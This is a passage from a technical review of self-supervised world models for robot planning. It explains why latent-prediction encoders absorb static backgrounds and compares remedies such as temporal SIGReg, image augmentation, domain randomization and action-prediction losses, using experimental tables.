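PLDM's action term seems important. Terver, Balestriero and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, trained a related model on a two-room task whose walls moved between episodes. The full model succeeded in 97% of attempts, and removing the action term caused collapse.

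### Why the latent fills with what stands still

The idea behind PLDM's smoothness term goes back at least to slow feature analysis, which Wiskott and Sejnowski introduced in 2002 to find features of a changing input that change as little as possible. According to *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the method minimises the average squared change of the features from one step to the next, while requiring each feature to have zero mean and unit variance and to be uncorrelated with the others. Without those requirements, the slowest feature would be a constant.

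Latent prediction with an anti-collapse term has nearly the same problem. Suppose a latent dimension must have variance 1 across the training data, and the predictor is the best linear predictor of its next value from its current one. If the dimension's values in neighbouring frames have correlation ρ, the mean squared error is 1 − ρ². The correlations below are illustrative.

| What the latent number records | Correlation between frames | Prediction error |
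|---|---|---|
| Television static, new in every frame | 0 | 1 |
| Block position, before the predictor has learned what actions do | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| Daylight that drifts slowly | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Tablecloth, fixed for the whole episode | 1 | 0 |

Encoding static incurs the maximum penalty, so training drops it. Encoding the cloth incurs no penalty and still satisfies the variance term, which only requires the latent number to differ between sequences. A cloth that never changed in the training data would have no variance, so a latent number could not encode it. The problem therefore arises when the recordings contain many cloths.

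Once the predictor learns how actions move the block, its error on the block might also fall close to zero. But by then the encoder may have used its latent capacity on the cloth, and encoding the block would no longer lower the loss.

Encoders trained by reconstruction also discard flicker when it is spread over many independent pixels. With latent prediction, encoding even a single bright lamp that switched on and off at random in each frame would increase the prediction loss, although a decoder would need the lamp's state to reconstruct the image.

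### The moving dot

Sobal and colleagues tested this prediction in a very simple world in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022). Each sequence shows one blurred dot in a square for 17 frames of 28 × 28 pixels. The action at each step is the dot's displacement, at most 0.14 of the square's side. They added a background of either independent random pixels or small photographs, and varied its brightness relative to the dot. In the changing condition, every frame had a new background. In the fixed condition, each sequence had its own background, which stayed the same throughout.

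Sobal and colleagues compared two latent-prediction methods with reconstruction. One used VICReg. The other, based on SimCLR, used InfoNCE, with the predicted and true latents of the same moment as the positive pair and latents from other sequences as negatives. They trained each method on a million sequences, then froze the networks. They encoded only the first frame of a sequence, ran the predictor forward through the actions, and trained a single linear layer to read the dot's position from every predicted latent. They tried 100 random hyperparameter settings for each type and level of noise and repeated the best one three times.

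All the methods found the dot in clean scenes and when the background changed in every frame. With a fixed background, both latent-prediction methods failed, whether the background was random pixels or photographs. Reconstruction located the dot in every condition with a background up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot. But with settings tuned on clean scenes, reconstruction failed on changing random pixels, while the latent-prediction methods handled higher levels of changing noise without retuning.

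Their theoretical explanation uses the VICReg loss and a background whose pixels hold normally distributed random values.

1. Let the encoder copy D background pixels into its D latent numbers and ignore the dot.
2. The background does not change within a sequence, so z_{t+1} = z_t. A predictor that ignores the action and returns its input has zero prediction error.
3. The background differs between sequences, so every latent number varies across the batch. If the noise is strong enough, the variance term is zero.
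4. The pixels are independent of one another, so the covariance term is zero.

The total loss is zero, its minimum, even though the latent contains no information about the dot. InfoNCE has the same problem. With very many negatives, it is lowest when positive pairs have identical latents and the latents spread evenly over a sphere, and an encoder of the fixed noise can satisfy both conditions. The proof shows that the loss does not distinguish this solution from a useful one. It does not show that training must arrive at this solution, and the evidence that training does so comes from the experiments.

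A second experiment suggests that even a small, simple fixed feature can cause trouble. Each image contained three dots in separate colour channels. Known actions moved one dot, unknown actions moved another, and the third stayed still for the whole sequence. The table gives the error in reading each dot's position, in units of the square's side length.

| Encoder | Dot moved by known actions | Dot moved by unknown actions | Stationary dot |
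|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Trained on the true positions | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Random weights, untrained | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

The controlled dot was harder to find in VICReg's latents than in those of an untrained network, so training had removed information about it. An encoder trained to predict actions did the opposite, keeping information about the controlled dot and losing it for the stationary one. A later section covers encoders of this type.

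Sobal and colleagues measured what a linear layer could decode from the latent, without using a goal image or planning. Reconstruction did well on this test, but its latent distance could still be a poor reward, because a latent that encodes the dot's position may also encode the background. They also used toy data, as they acknowledged, and tried only two anti-collapse methods.

Later work has supported both halves of the result. According to Karmann and colleagues, other researchers have since reproduced the failure with noise that changes at different speeds and with other predictive architectures. On the favourable side, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, derive a bound that links latent prediction error during training to how far a planner falls short of the best plan. In their validation experiments, predicting latents was more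 robust than predicting the input when observations were unpredictable, as they are with changing noise. A fixed background is perfectly predictable, so this advantage does not carry over to it.

### Planning with a background fixed per episode

The moving-dot experiment did not show whether slow features harm a planner that uses latent distance as its cost. Karmann and colleagues tested this in September 2026 on four simulated tasks: Push-T, the two rooms, moving a cube, and reaching with a small arm. They replaced the plain backgrounds with a wood texture, using a new crop for each rollout, and included the texture in the training images. They then used the cross-entropy method to plan towards goal images 25 steps ahead.

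The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Model | Cube | Push-T | Reaching | Two rooms | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 43.6 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 28.8 | 20.4 |
| LeWM, SIGReg also across time | 55.2 | 14.4 | 49.2 | 48.0 | 41.7 |
| LeWM with action prediction | 76.0 | 83.6 | 49.2 | 100.0 | 77.2 |
| MotionJEPA | 78.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 | 99.6 | 81.8 |

Maes and colleagues tested LeWM on clean Push-T with goals equally far ahead, and it succeeded on 94% of attempts. The two studies trained their models separately, but that can't explain a gap as large as 94% versus 4%.

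A goal mismatch is probably not the cause. Karmann and colleagues followed LeWM's original protocol, which takes the start and goal from the same recorded episode, so the goal image should show the same crop of wood as the observations, though they do not say so explicitly. If the crops matched, the distractor gap was zero, and the latent more likely held too little information about the block for the distance to respond to it.

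Their tests on the video games support this. In a version of Pong, they measured a network's error in predicting each feature from the latent, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing the average. LeWM's error was 0.003 for the slowly changing scoreboard but about 1.0 for the ball and bats. An untrained encoder's error was 0.143 for the ball. In a side-scroller where a dinosaur jumps over cacti, the error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 early in training, then rose back to 1.0. A developer watching only the training loss would not have noticed this.

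A hyperparameter search cut LeWM's average error on Pong, the simplest game, from 0.658 to 0.061, but the error after tuning was still 0.282 in the side-scroller and 0.760 in a golf game with moving obstacles.

### Responses to slow features

The remedies proposed in 2026 mostly force the latent to vary within an episode as well as between episodes. LeWM applies SIGReg to a batch of latents from different episodes, so the encoder can satisfy it with features that stay fixed within each episode, as it can when negatives come from other episodes. The variant in the second row of the table also applies SIGReg across latents from different moments in an episode, which is roughly like adding same-episode negatives. This change doubled the mean success rate.

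*Temporally Centered SIGReg Improves LeWorldModel Representations for Robot Policy Learning* (2026) explains what goes wrong in terms of variance. It splits each latent into its average over a short window of time and a remainder, which holds whatever changed within the window. SIGReg examines the latent along random directions. If the two parts are uncorrelated, their variances along each direction add up:

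var(latent) = var(window average) + var(remainder)

SIGReg fixes the total variance of the latent, and the persistent part takes most of it. If the total is 1 and the persistent part takes 0.9, changes within the window have a standard deviation of only √0.1 ≈ 0.32. These can include small but decisive changes, such as the motion of a gripper, so the paper proposes a temporally centred version of SIGReg. However, it targets robot policies, which can learn to amplify a small signal in the latent, whereas a plain distance does not amplify it.

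MotionJEPA instead uses the difference between consecutive images. Subtracting one frame from the next cancels every pixel that did not change, including the wood texture. A second encoder turns this difference image into a latent, and a small network is trained to predict that latent from z_t and z_{t+1}. It can do so only if z_t and z_{t+1} contain what changed between the frames. A weak SIGReg term on the main latent keeps information about the static scene. When Karmann and colleagues removed that term, mean success in the planning test fell from 81.8% to 65.4%. The extra networks are needed only during training.

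MotionJEPA uses no action labels, and adding action prediction raised its mean to 86.4%. With goals 50 steps ahead, MotionJEPA averaged 70.3% and LeWM 11.8%, though MotionJEPA reached only 28.0% on Push-T. In 2022, Sobal and colleagues suggested using image differences as the model's input, but warned that this could discard useful background. MotionJEPA partly avoids this problem by using the differences as a training target and keeping ordinary images as the input.

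The difference image contains everything that moves, including a person walking behind the table, so this training encourages the latent to encode moving distractors. Karmann and colleagues tested only static distractors.

A latent that keeps the block may still not give a useful distance. Karmann and colleagues moved the game state in a straight line from one configuration to another, then divided the length of the resulting latent path by the straight-line distance between its ends. A ratio of 1 means a straight path. MotionJEPA's ratios were 2.8 to 5.8 across the three games. The tuned version of LeWM with SIGReg across time had ratios of 15.6 to 26.7, even though most features could be read from its latents more accurately than from plain LeWM's. When the path winds this much, the latent distance to the goal can rise and fall while the state moves steadily towards it.

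Predictability alone may not determine which features the encoder keeps. Levy (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, points out that features can help predict one another. The colour of a traffic light is hard to forecast, but it helps forecast whether the cars will stop. In Levy's controlled experiments, unpredictable features were better represented when they helped predict others. This is useful for tasks that depend on such features, but it applies to distractors too. If a switch on the wall starts a background fan a moment later, training encourages the encoder to represent the switch, even though neither is related to the block.

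### A canvas colour the model never met

The encoders discussed so far trained on images that contained the distractor. In May 2026, Maes and colleagues tested the opposite case by training LeWM, PLDM and DINO-WM on ordinary Push-T recordings and changing the scene's appearance only during planning. Success rates are in per cent.

| What changed | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20.0 |
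| Colour of the canvas | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Colour of the pusher | 12.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| Colour of the block | 22.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Colour of the target marker | 14.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Size of the pusher | 22.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |

These experiments used latent distance as the planning cost, so they test it directly. The goal image probably had the new canvas colour too, because Maes and colleagues took the start and goal from the same recorded trajectory, 25 steps apart, and their platform keeps a changed colour constant through an episode. They do not describe a test with the old canvas colour in the goal image, so the results do not measure the effect of a mismatch between the goal image and the current scene.

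If the new canvas only shifted every latent by the same amount, the shift would cancel out of the distance when the goal image had the same canvas. The fall from 50.8% to 6.0% therefore points to unfamiliar images as the cause. Either the encoder gave unreliable latents for the block on the new canvas, or the predictor failed on latents unlike those it had trained on. A sweep over background colours fits this explanation. LeWM's success stayed high near the original white and along shades of green, the colour of the target marker in the normal scene, but collapsed for strong reds, blues and purples.

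With nothing changed, the models scored far below their results in the same paper's main comparison, where LeWM succeeded in 94% of attempts, PLDM in 78% and DINO-WM in 92%. The main comparison took its starts and goals from recordings of an expert, the same kind of data the models had trained on. The table above takes them from recordings of a random policy, which leaves the pusher and block in arrangements that an expert seldom produces, so even the baseline tested the models on unfamiliar situations.

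DINO-WM's drop from 20% to 10% is smaller than LeWM's, but it is weak evidence that DINO-WM's latents resist a new background, because the model had already lost most of its ability before the canvas changed. The scores for altered scenes are all multiples of 2, which suggests 50 attempts per condition. If so, DINO-WM went from 10 successes to 5, a difference of about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. LeWM's fall is well outside that range. Maes and colleagues also give no score for a planner that ignores the goal, so some of DINO-WM's remaining 10% could be lucky or very easy cases.

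Another test added coloured squares to the camera image. All the models tolerated a few squares, but their performance fell steeply as the number grew. The squares were drawn at random places at the start of each episode and stayed there. They could cover the block or the pusher, so the drop in performance reflects both distraction and hidden objects. Moving look-alikes of the target raise different problems, which a later section covers.

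Maes and colleagues also checked whether the world model's prediction errors explained the failures. They ran 256 attempts in each of four settings, ranging from expert training data to random-policy data with every visual feature altered. Errors grew as the settings became less familiar, but within each setting, successful and failed attempts had largely the same range of errors. The average error over a trajectory may be the wrong measure, since only errors that differ between candidate plans can change which plan the planner picks.

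### What frozen pretrained features change

In DINO-WM, the prediction loss does not update the encoder, DINOv2, so training on recordings with fixed backgrounds cannot remove the block from the latent the way the wood texture did in LeWM. If DINOv2 encodes the block at the start of training, it still does at the end. DINOv2 was also trained on a general image collection with far more colours and surfaces than one simulated game contains.

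But a frozen encoder doesn't learn to ignore anything either. It encodes the canvas along with the block, so if the canvas looks different in the goal image, that difference adds to the latent distance. The predictor can also fail on an unfamiliar scene, because it has trained only on latents from the original one. DINO-WM's losses in PointMaze, covered two sections below, show that pretraining alone does not remove the problem.

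Sermanet and colleagues found something similar in 2017 with weaker features. Plain ImageNet features failed as a reward for pouring, but the same network succeeded after further training with two cameras. DINOv2 features are much more useful for planning. Zhou and colleagues' planner, DINO-WM, reached 90% success with them on clean Push-T, but nothing irrelevant varied in those scenes. The wood-texture test did not include DINO-WM, and the canvas test started it from situations where it already failed four times out of five. A fairer test would start it from expert states and change only the canvas, once with a goal image showing the new canvas and once with the old goal image.

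## Image augmentation and domain randomization

Training never gave the latent-prediction models that failed in the wood-texture test pairs of images with the same arrangement of objects on different textures, so they were not taught that the texture was irrelevant. Image augmentation creates such pairs from ordinary recordings by altering the camera images, for instance by shifting or recolouring them. The network is then trained to treat the original and altered images alike.

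Most of the evidence comes from agents that learned from the true task reward and had no goal image, so it applies only indirectly to rewards based on latent distance.

### Three ways to make two copies match

*CURL* (Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel, 2020) augmented each observation twice and treated the two versions as the positive pair in a contrastive loss, with augmented versions of other observations as negatives. The encoder learned from both this loss and the true reward. After 100,000 steps on each of 16 simulated control tasks, CURL's median performance was 1.9 times that of Dreamer.

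The loss is InfoNCE, as in temporal contrast, but the positive is another copy of the same frame instead of a neighbouring frame. A neighbouring frame shows the same tablecloth, so in the earlier example with 255 negatives, an encoder that registered only the cloth reached a loss of 0.012. Suppose that the program instead recolours two copies of one frame independently, so that their cloths look as different as cloths from two separate attempts. The positive then has a similarity of 0, like the negatives, and the cloth-only encoder's loss rises to log 256 ≈ 5.55. The loss of an encoder that registers only the block stays at about 1.79, so training now favours the block. Cropping the copies without recolouring them leaves the cloth looking the same in both, so the cloth-only encoder's loss stays at 0.012.

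SODA, the method of Hansen and Wang, has no negatives. The encoder f maps an altered image o′ to a latent, and two small networks, a projection g and a predictor h, turn that latent into 100 numbers. Slowly updated copies of f and g, written f̄ and ḡ, process the original image o. Training minimises

L = ‖ẑ/‖ẑ‖ − z*/‖z*‖‖², with ẑ = h(g(f(o′))) and z* = ḡ(f̄(o))

As with latent prediction, this loss would be zero if the encoder collapsed and gave every image the same latent. Hansen and Wang argue that this does not happen because the slow updates make such solutions unstable, and because the reinforcement-learning agent shares the encoder and could not learn from identical latents. An encoder trained only to measure distance would not have an agent's learning to prevent collapse, so it would need a substitute such as negatives or a variance term.

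RAD and DrQ feed altered images straight into reinforcement learning. This is sound if the alteration τ leaves the value of every action unchanged, so that Q(s, a) = Q(τ(s), a). Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, found that small shifts cause little trouble but stronger alterations make learning unstable. The training target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next image. If the program alters the next image at random, the same experience produces a different target each time. Their method, SVEA, computes the target y from the next image without the strong alteration, and trains the value network to predict it from both versions of the current image:

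L = ½ (Q(s, a) − y)² + ½ (Q(τ(s), a) − y)²

SVEA needed less experience than DrQ in 27 of 30 combinations of task and augmentation. DrQ could match SVEA by averaging over more augmented copies, but training then took about six times as long.

None of these losses directly minimises the Euclidean distance between the two latents. SVEA's loss compares value estimates, so the latents can differ in any way that doesn't change those estimates. SODA's predictor can also correct for differences between the latents, and CURL multiplies one latent by a learned matrix before comparing it with the other. A goal-image reward would therefore need either a loss on the latents themselves or a distance computed on the outputs that the loss compares.

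### What the encoder stops registering

In principle, the encoder becomes insensitive to whatever the alterations vary and keeps the rest. The formal version of this idea comes from von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They describe an image as x = f(c, s), where the content c is everything the alterations leave unchanged and the style s is everything they can change. An altered copy x̃ has the same c and a new s. The encoder e outputs as many numbers as there are content variables, each between 0 and 1, and training minimises

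E‖e(x) − e(x̃)‖² − H(e(x))

The entropy H is largest when the outputs spread evenly over their range, so maximizing it prevents collapse. InfoNCE approximates this objective when there are many negatives. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that every smooth encoder that minimizes the objective has the form e(x) = h(c), where h is invertible, so the latent holds all the information about the content and none about the style.

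1. An encoder that depends only on c gives both copies the same output, and it can also spread its outputs evenly. It therefore brings both terms to their lowest possible values at once.
2. Any other encoder that reaches the minimum must also give both copies the same output. If its output depended on style anywhere, some alterations would change it, and the first term would be greater than zero.
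3. The output therefore depends on content alone. Because it is also evenly spread, it cannot merge different contents, so h is invertible.

The split between content and style depends on the alterations and not on the task. This creates several problems for a robot:

- Cropping moves the block within the image, so the block's position in the frame becomes style.
- Recolouring doesn't move a person walking behind the table, so the person's position counts as content.
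- The theorem requires that each image determine everything about the scene. An arm that hides the block breaks this condition.
- The number of outputs has to match the number of content variables. In simulations by von Kügelgen and colleagues, surplus outputs picked up some style because doing so increased the entropy. A latent with hundreds of numbers could therefore still have room for the tablecloth.
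- The theorem assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

Even if all the conditions held, an invertible h would not guarantee a good distance. It preserves information about the block's position, but it may distort the latent space so much that the distance increases as the block approaches its goal.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also trained encoders on rendered images of seven kinds of object with known positions and colours. Colour distortion removed hue from the latent and preserved the object's position, while cropping removed position and, if the crops were large enough, preserved hue. But the principle does not always hold, because the latent did not always preserve the kind of object, even though neither alteration changes it. A simple readout identified the kind of object in 42% of images after training with colour distortion alone and 28% with large crops alone, compared with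 at least 97% when training combined the two. With a single type of alteration, the encoder appears to have reached a low loss through shortcuts that ignored shape.

### Crops, recolouring and overlaid photographs

A random convolution is a common form of recolouring. It replaces each pixel with a weighted mixture of the colours around it, using the same random weights across the image. An overlay blends the camera image with an unrelated photograph. Hansen and Wang blended them equally, using photographs from a collection of 1.8 million scenes.

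| Alteration | What it varies | What both copies still share | On a new tablecloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small crop or shift | Where everything sits in the frame | Colours, textures and relative positions | No help |
| Recolouring | Colour, and with a convolution some fine texture | Shapes, positions and the outlines of patterns | Helps with the colour, less with a checked pattern |
| Overlaid photograph | Colour and pattern across the whole image | The original scene, at half strength | Helps with both, as far as the cloth resembles added clutter |

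Crops help on clean tasks because the agent has few images to learn from. A value network with little data can memorise exact pixel patterns, and shifting every image by a few pixels makes memorising harder without changing which action is best. As reported earlier, cropping raised SAC's average score on the clean tasks of the Distracting Control Suite from 265 to 836. But a plain background is still plain after cropping, so the network learns nothing about other backgrounds.

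Hansen and colleagues trained agents in clean scenes and tested them with strongly randomised colours or with natural video in place of the sky. The table gives the agents' returns averaged over five tasks. The figures for RAD and SODA come from Hansen and Wang.

| Method | Strong alteration | New colours | Video sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | None, crops only | 568 | 521 |
| DrQ | None, shifts only | 603 | 578 |
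| SODA | Random convolution | 850 | 583 |
| SODA | Overlay | 826 | 810 |
| SVEA | Random convolution | 895 | 687 |
| SVEA | Overlay | 889 | 848 |

Recolouring by random convolution improved scores for new colours much more than for video. Hansen and Wang suspect that a random convolution covers fewer kinds of variation than an overlay because it doesn't change colour and texture locally. Overlays also worked on new colours, probably in part because blending in a photograph shifts the colour of every region. Grooten and colleagues later measured much lower scores for SODA on two of these tasks, so the pattern across the table is more reliable than any single difference.

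These results date from 2020 and 2021. Since then, methods have improved mainly on replaced backgrounds, as the hard video scores reported earlier show. On new colours, the score of 806 reported for a 2026 system is no better than SVEA's original score.

Overlays have another weakness for training a goal distance. Hansen and Wang's agents trained in a single clean scene, so the background never varied and training did not push the encoder to represent it. If the recordings contain many tablecloths, both copies still show the original cloth underneath the photograph. A contrastive loss with negatives from other attempts would reward the encoder for representing the cloth, just as temporal contrast does.

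### Altering the goal image separately

When a method uses a goal image, its designer must also choose whether to apply the same augmentation to the goal and the observation. *GHIL-Glue* (Hatch, Balakrishna et al., 2024) studies this choice in robots whose goal images come from a generative model. Given an instruction and the current camera image, the model produces an image of the scene about 20 steps ahead, and a policy chooses actions to reach it. The generated images differ from real camera images in colour, contrast, sharpness and sometimes the shapes of objects, so every attempt involves a mismatch between the goal and what the camera records.

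Image augmentation usually applies the same random crop and colour change to the camera image and the goal image in each training example. Hatch and colleagues drew them separately for each image. They tested this on CALVIN, a simulated arm at a desk that receives up to five instructions in a row. Training used three desks, and testing used a fourth with different colours and layout. For SuSIE, whose policy compares a camera image with a generated goal image, separate augmentation raised the average number of instructions completed in a row from 2.94 to 3.51 and the share of runs that completed all five from 30% to 46%.

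UniPi, another system, improved much less, from 1.02 to 1.10. It generates a whole video, and its policy takes both the current image and the goal from that video, so the two images already look alike. That probably explains why training for a mismatch between them made little difference.

Hatch and colleagues also trained a classifier to estimate whether moving from the current image to a proposed goal image would advance the instruction. The classifier resembles a goal distance more than the policy does, because it compares two images and returns a score. Using it to pick the best of several goals raised SuSIE's average by only 0.02 when all the training used shared alterations, and by 0.18 when it used separate ones. On a physical robot, the classifier and separate alterations together raised successes from 65 to 84 out of 120 attempts. These experiments are direct evidence that a network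 comparing an observation with a mismatched goal benefits from separate alterations, although they did not use latent distance as a reward.

The benefit for a latent distance follows from the earlier formula. Suppose the latent is (u, wc), where u is the block's position, c is the shade of the cloth and w is the encoder's weight on the shade. Training uses pairs of frames from the same recording and fits the squared latent distance to the squared task gap, which could be estimated from the number of steps between the frames. The error on each pair is then w²(c − c′)², where c and c′ are the shades in the two images.

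With a shared alteration, c and c′ are always equal, so the error is zero whatever w is, and the encoder can keep encoding the cloth at full strength. With separate alterations that give each shade a variance of 1, the average error is 2w². Lowering w from 1 to 0.1 reduces this error from 2 to 0.02, so training drives w toward zero, which removes the cloth's shade from the latent.

The effect appears when the goal photograph shows a plain cloth and the robot works on a checked one. The earlier example had a task gap of 1 and a distractor gap of 2, and moving the block 0.1 closer lowered the distance by only 0.043. With w at 0.1, the distractor gap shrinks to 0.2, and the same movement lowers the distance by 0.098, from 1.020 to 0.922. In a clean scene, it would lower the distance by 0.1.

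Images should be altered when training the encoder, not when computing the reward. If w were still 1, altering both the current and goal images for every reward computation would make the squared distance for a finished task random, with an average of 2. The value network would then receive noisy targets, which SVEA avoids by leaving the next image unaltered.

Some agents already combine augmentation with a latent reward. *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains a value network to reach goals that are latents of recorded frames. The reward is the change in exp(2 cos θ − 2) from one frame to the next, where θ is the angle between the frame's latent and the goal latent. Training uses random crops and changes in brightness. It also mixes each goal latent with a random vector, weighted up to one half, so the goal seldom matches a real frame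 exactly. But 80% of the goals come from at most 50 steps ahead in the same trajectory as the current frame and normally share its background, so the network gets little practice with goals set against a different background.

### When the alteration erases the goal

Suppose the goal image shows a red block on the left and a blue block on the right, but the blocks in front of the robot are the other way round. Let −1 mean left and +1 mean right, and let the encoder record the red block's position followed by the blue block's. The goal latent is (−1, 1), the current latent is (1, −1), and the distance between them is √8 ≈ 2.83.

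Now suppose training recoloured the images so strongly that the encoder ignores colour. It encodes only that one block is on the left and one is on the right, so both scenes have the latent (−1, 1). The distance is zero before the robot moves, and the agent receives the highest possible reward for doing nothing. Altering the goal image separately does not help, because the latent no longer contains the information that distinguishes the two arrangements.

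Crops can erase position in a similar way. Hansen and Wang cropped images from 100 × 100 pixels to 84 × 84, so two independent crops of the same image differ by 5 to 6 pixels on average in each direction. If each pixel covers a centimetre of table, an encoder fully invariant to these shifts could not distinguish a block at its target from one 5 cm away by its position in the frame alone. It could still use the block's position relative to the table edge or another fixed landmark, because a crop shifts everything together. A bare table that fills the view has no such landmark.

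In Hansen and Wang's pushing task, which has a yellow cube and a red disc, SODA with recolouring scored about the same as plain cropping in the training scene (14.4 against 14.5). It scored lower than plain cropping when the scene had new colours (1.4 against 7.2) or video backgrounds (−4.5 against 0.9). Hansen and Wang don't explain the lower scores, but recolouring may have removed the colours that distinguish the cube from the disc.

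A similar task in the SVEA experiments complicates that explanation, because recolouring helped when the robot had to push a cube to a red mark. The table gives the success rate in the training scene and across 25 test scenes with new cameras, colours, lighting and backgrounds. Hansen and colleagues tried two kinds of encoder, a convolutional network and a transformer, which processes the image as a set of patches.

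| Method | Convolutional, training | Convolutional, test | Transformer, training | Transformer, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ, shifts only | 76% | 26% | 73% | 5% |
| DrQ with recolouring | 13% | 12% | 8% | 7% |
| SVEA with recolouring | 72% | 48% | 82% | 17% |

Recolouring therefore doesn't necessarily ruin a task with a coloured target. Training on the true reward may preserve useful colour information, since the agent loses reward if it confuses the cube with the mark. An encoder trained only to match altered copies isn't penalised for discarding that information. It is safer to alter only features that could never distinguish a finished task from an unfinished one.

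### Randomizing the scene itself

Augmentation changes the pixels after the camera has recorded them. Domain randomization changes the scene before the simulator renders it, for example by replacing the tablecloth, moving the lamp or shifting the camera. Dupuis, Rabarisoa and colleagues (2022), in *Domain invariant Q-learning for model-free robust continuous control under visual distractions*, argue that domain randomization suits control better. Cutting out or distorting parts of an image can destroy information about the distances between objects, while a simulator can change the background without moving any object. It can also change the cloth without changing the red block's colour, which avoids the problem in the colour example. The drawback is that domain randomization requires a simulator or a person to change the real scene.

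Their method, DIQL, renders the same state twice at every step. One image is clean, and the other has a moving camera, altered colours and a video background. The value network then has four prediction errors, one for each pairing of a current image i with a next image j:

L_ij = (Q(o_i, a) − r − γ max Q(o′_j, a′))²

Training minimises the sum of the four errors plus β times their variance. The variance penalty discourages the network from doing well on clean images but badly on distracted ones.

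Dupuis and colleagues trained agents for 500,000 steps on the Distracting Control Suite, with all three distractors moving, and tested them with unseen videos. Across five levels of difficulty, DIQL scored about 30% higher than SAC trained on distracted images alone. A version that averaged the errors over the clean and distracted renderings, without a loss tying the two together, did better than SAC on clean scenes but worse on distracted ones.

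The same holds for an encoder trained without a task reward. Unpaired variation can even make such an encoder more sensitive to distractors, as it did with the wood texture in LeWM's training images and the lamp in the reconstruction example. A goal-distance encoder could instead train on pairs of renderings that show the block in the same place on different cloths, with a loss that pulls their latents together. The distance between the two latents in each pair then directly measures the distractor gap.

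### Outside the range, and the cost of widening it

Training an agent to ignore one kind of visual change does not reliably make it ignore another. Hansen and Wang trained SAC with randomised colours and tested it with video in place of the sky. The agent averaged 503 over the five tasks, slightly below the 521 for SAC trained with cropping alone.

One version of DIQL trained with changing colours and backgrounds but a still camera. Its score fell by more than half when the test added camera movement at the same intensity. A version trained with all three distractors lost a little under 40% of its score when their intensity doubled from 0.1 to 0.2. Another, trained at 0.2, lost roughly 30% when the intensity rose to 0.3, but its scores were lower overall. None of these training ranges includes a moving look-alike of the target, which recolouring and background videos do not create.

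Training with broader variation often lowers performance. On Hansen and Wang's pushing task, SAC with randomised colours scored 9.3 in the original scene, compared with 14.5 for SAC with cropping only, though the runs varied widely. Its score fell only modestly in altered scenes, to 7.8 with new colours and 7.0 with video backgrounds. DIQL also performed somewhat worse on clean scenes. Dupuis and colleagues attribute the lower scores from harder training scenes to keeping the network size and training time fixed as the task grew harder.

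Part of this drawback comes from how the variation enters training. Adding recoloured images directly to DrQ's training cut its success in the training scene from 76% to 13%, while SVEA kept 72% with the same recolouring. A goal-distance encoder trained before the agent starts practising would avoid noisy value targets, but it would still have to represent every appearance with the same limited network. The PointMaze comparison in the next section tests domain randomization in planning.

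## Encoders trained on what actions can change

Augmentation and domain randomization require someone to decide in advance which features don't matter. Robot recordings offer another way to identify them, because they usually include the action the robot took between each pair of images. An action moves the arm, and the arm may move the block, but no action changes the tablecloth or the daylight. An encoder that keeps only the information linking images to actions might therefore drop the background without anyone having to specify it.

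### Predicting the action between two images

Inverse-dynamics training gives a small network h the latents of two consecutive images and trains it to output the action between them:

L_inv = ‖h(z_t, z_{t+1}) − a_t‖²

Suppose the arm moves one unit left (−1) or right (+1) at random. If the latents contain nothing useful, the best guess of the move is always 0, and the error is 1. If they record the arm's position, the error falls to 0. If they record only the daylight, the error stays at 1, because the light changes the same way whichever direction the arm moves.

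Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, added this loss to latent prediction. With g as the predictor, their model minimises

L = ‖g(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖² + λ L_inv

The method has no decoder, negatives or variance term. The inverse-dynamics loss alone prevents collapse, because an encoder that mapped every image to the same latent would give h no information about the action. The table shows how encoding different features would affect the two losses.

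| What the latent records | Latent-prediction loss | Inverse-dynamics loss |
|---|---|---|
| Arm position | Small once the predictor has learned what actions do | Falls |
| Person walking about at random | Rises | No change |
| Tablecloth, fixed for the episode | No change | No change |
| Block, while the arm is elsewhere | No change | No change |

The loss therefore penalises encoding a randomly moving distractor, but neither penalises nor rewards encoding a static one. This is still better than a variance term or SIGReg, which the encoder can satisfy by encoding the cloth. But the loss also doesn't reward encoding a block that the arm isn't touching.

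Ivashkov and colleagues tested the random case in a small world of coloured dots, where actions moved one dot and another moved by itself. Almost all the variation in the 64-number latent lay along two directions, matching the controlled dot's two coordinates, so the encoder had ignored the other dot. They also trained encoders on a triangle that moved and turned. When the actions controlled only its position, a decoder trained afterwards drew a round blur in the right place. When the actions also controlled rotation, it drew a sharp triangle. None of these tests used a goal image or a background that stayed fixed within an episode.

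Their planning tests used clean scenes, with latent distance to a goal image as the cost. The start and goal were 25 steps apart in the same recording. The model matched a SIGReg version on three two-dimensional tasks and succeeded in 84% of attempts at moving a cube, compared with 59% for the SIGReg version. The weight λ needed tuning for each task, from 0.1 for the two-room task to 30 for Push-T. With λ at 0.1, success on the reaching task fell almost to the level of random actions.

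On Push-T, the latents encoded less about the block than about the pusher, which fits the table, since the pusher's own movement reveals the action. A linear readout explained 99% of the variance in the pusher's position but 66% of the variance in the block's orientation. With SIGReg, it explained 95% and 93%.

The closest test with a distractor is Karmann and colleagues' wood-texture experiment, described earlier, in which adding action prediction to LeWM raised mean planning success from 20.4% to 77.2%. That model kept SIGReg, which may have helped it encode the block while action prediction made it encode the pusher.

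### A theory of distractors that ignore the agent

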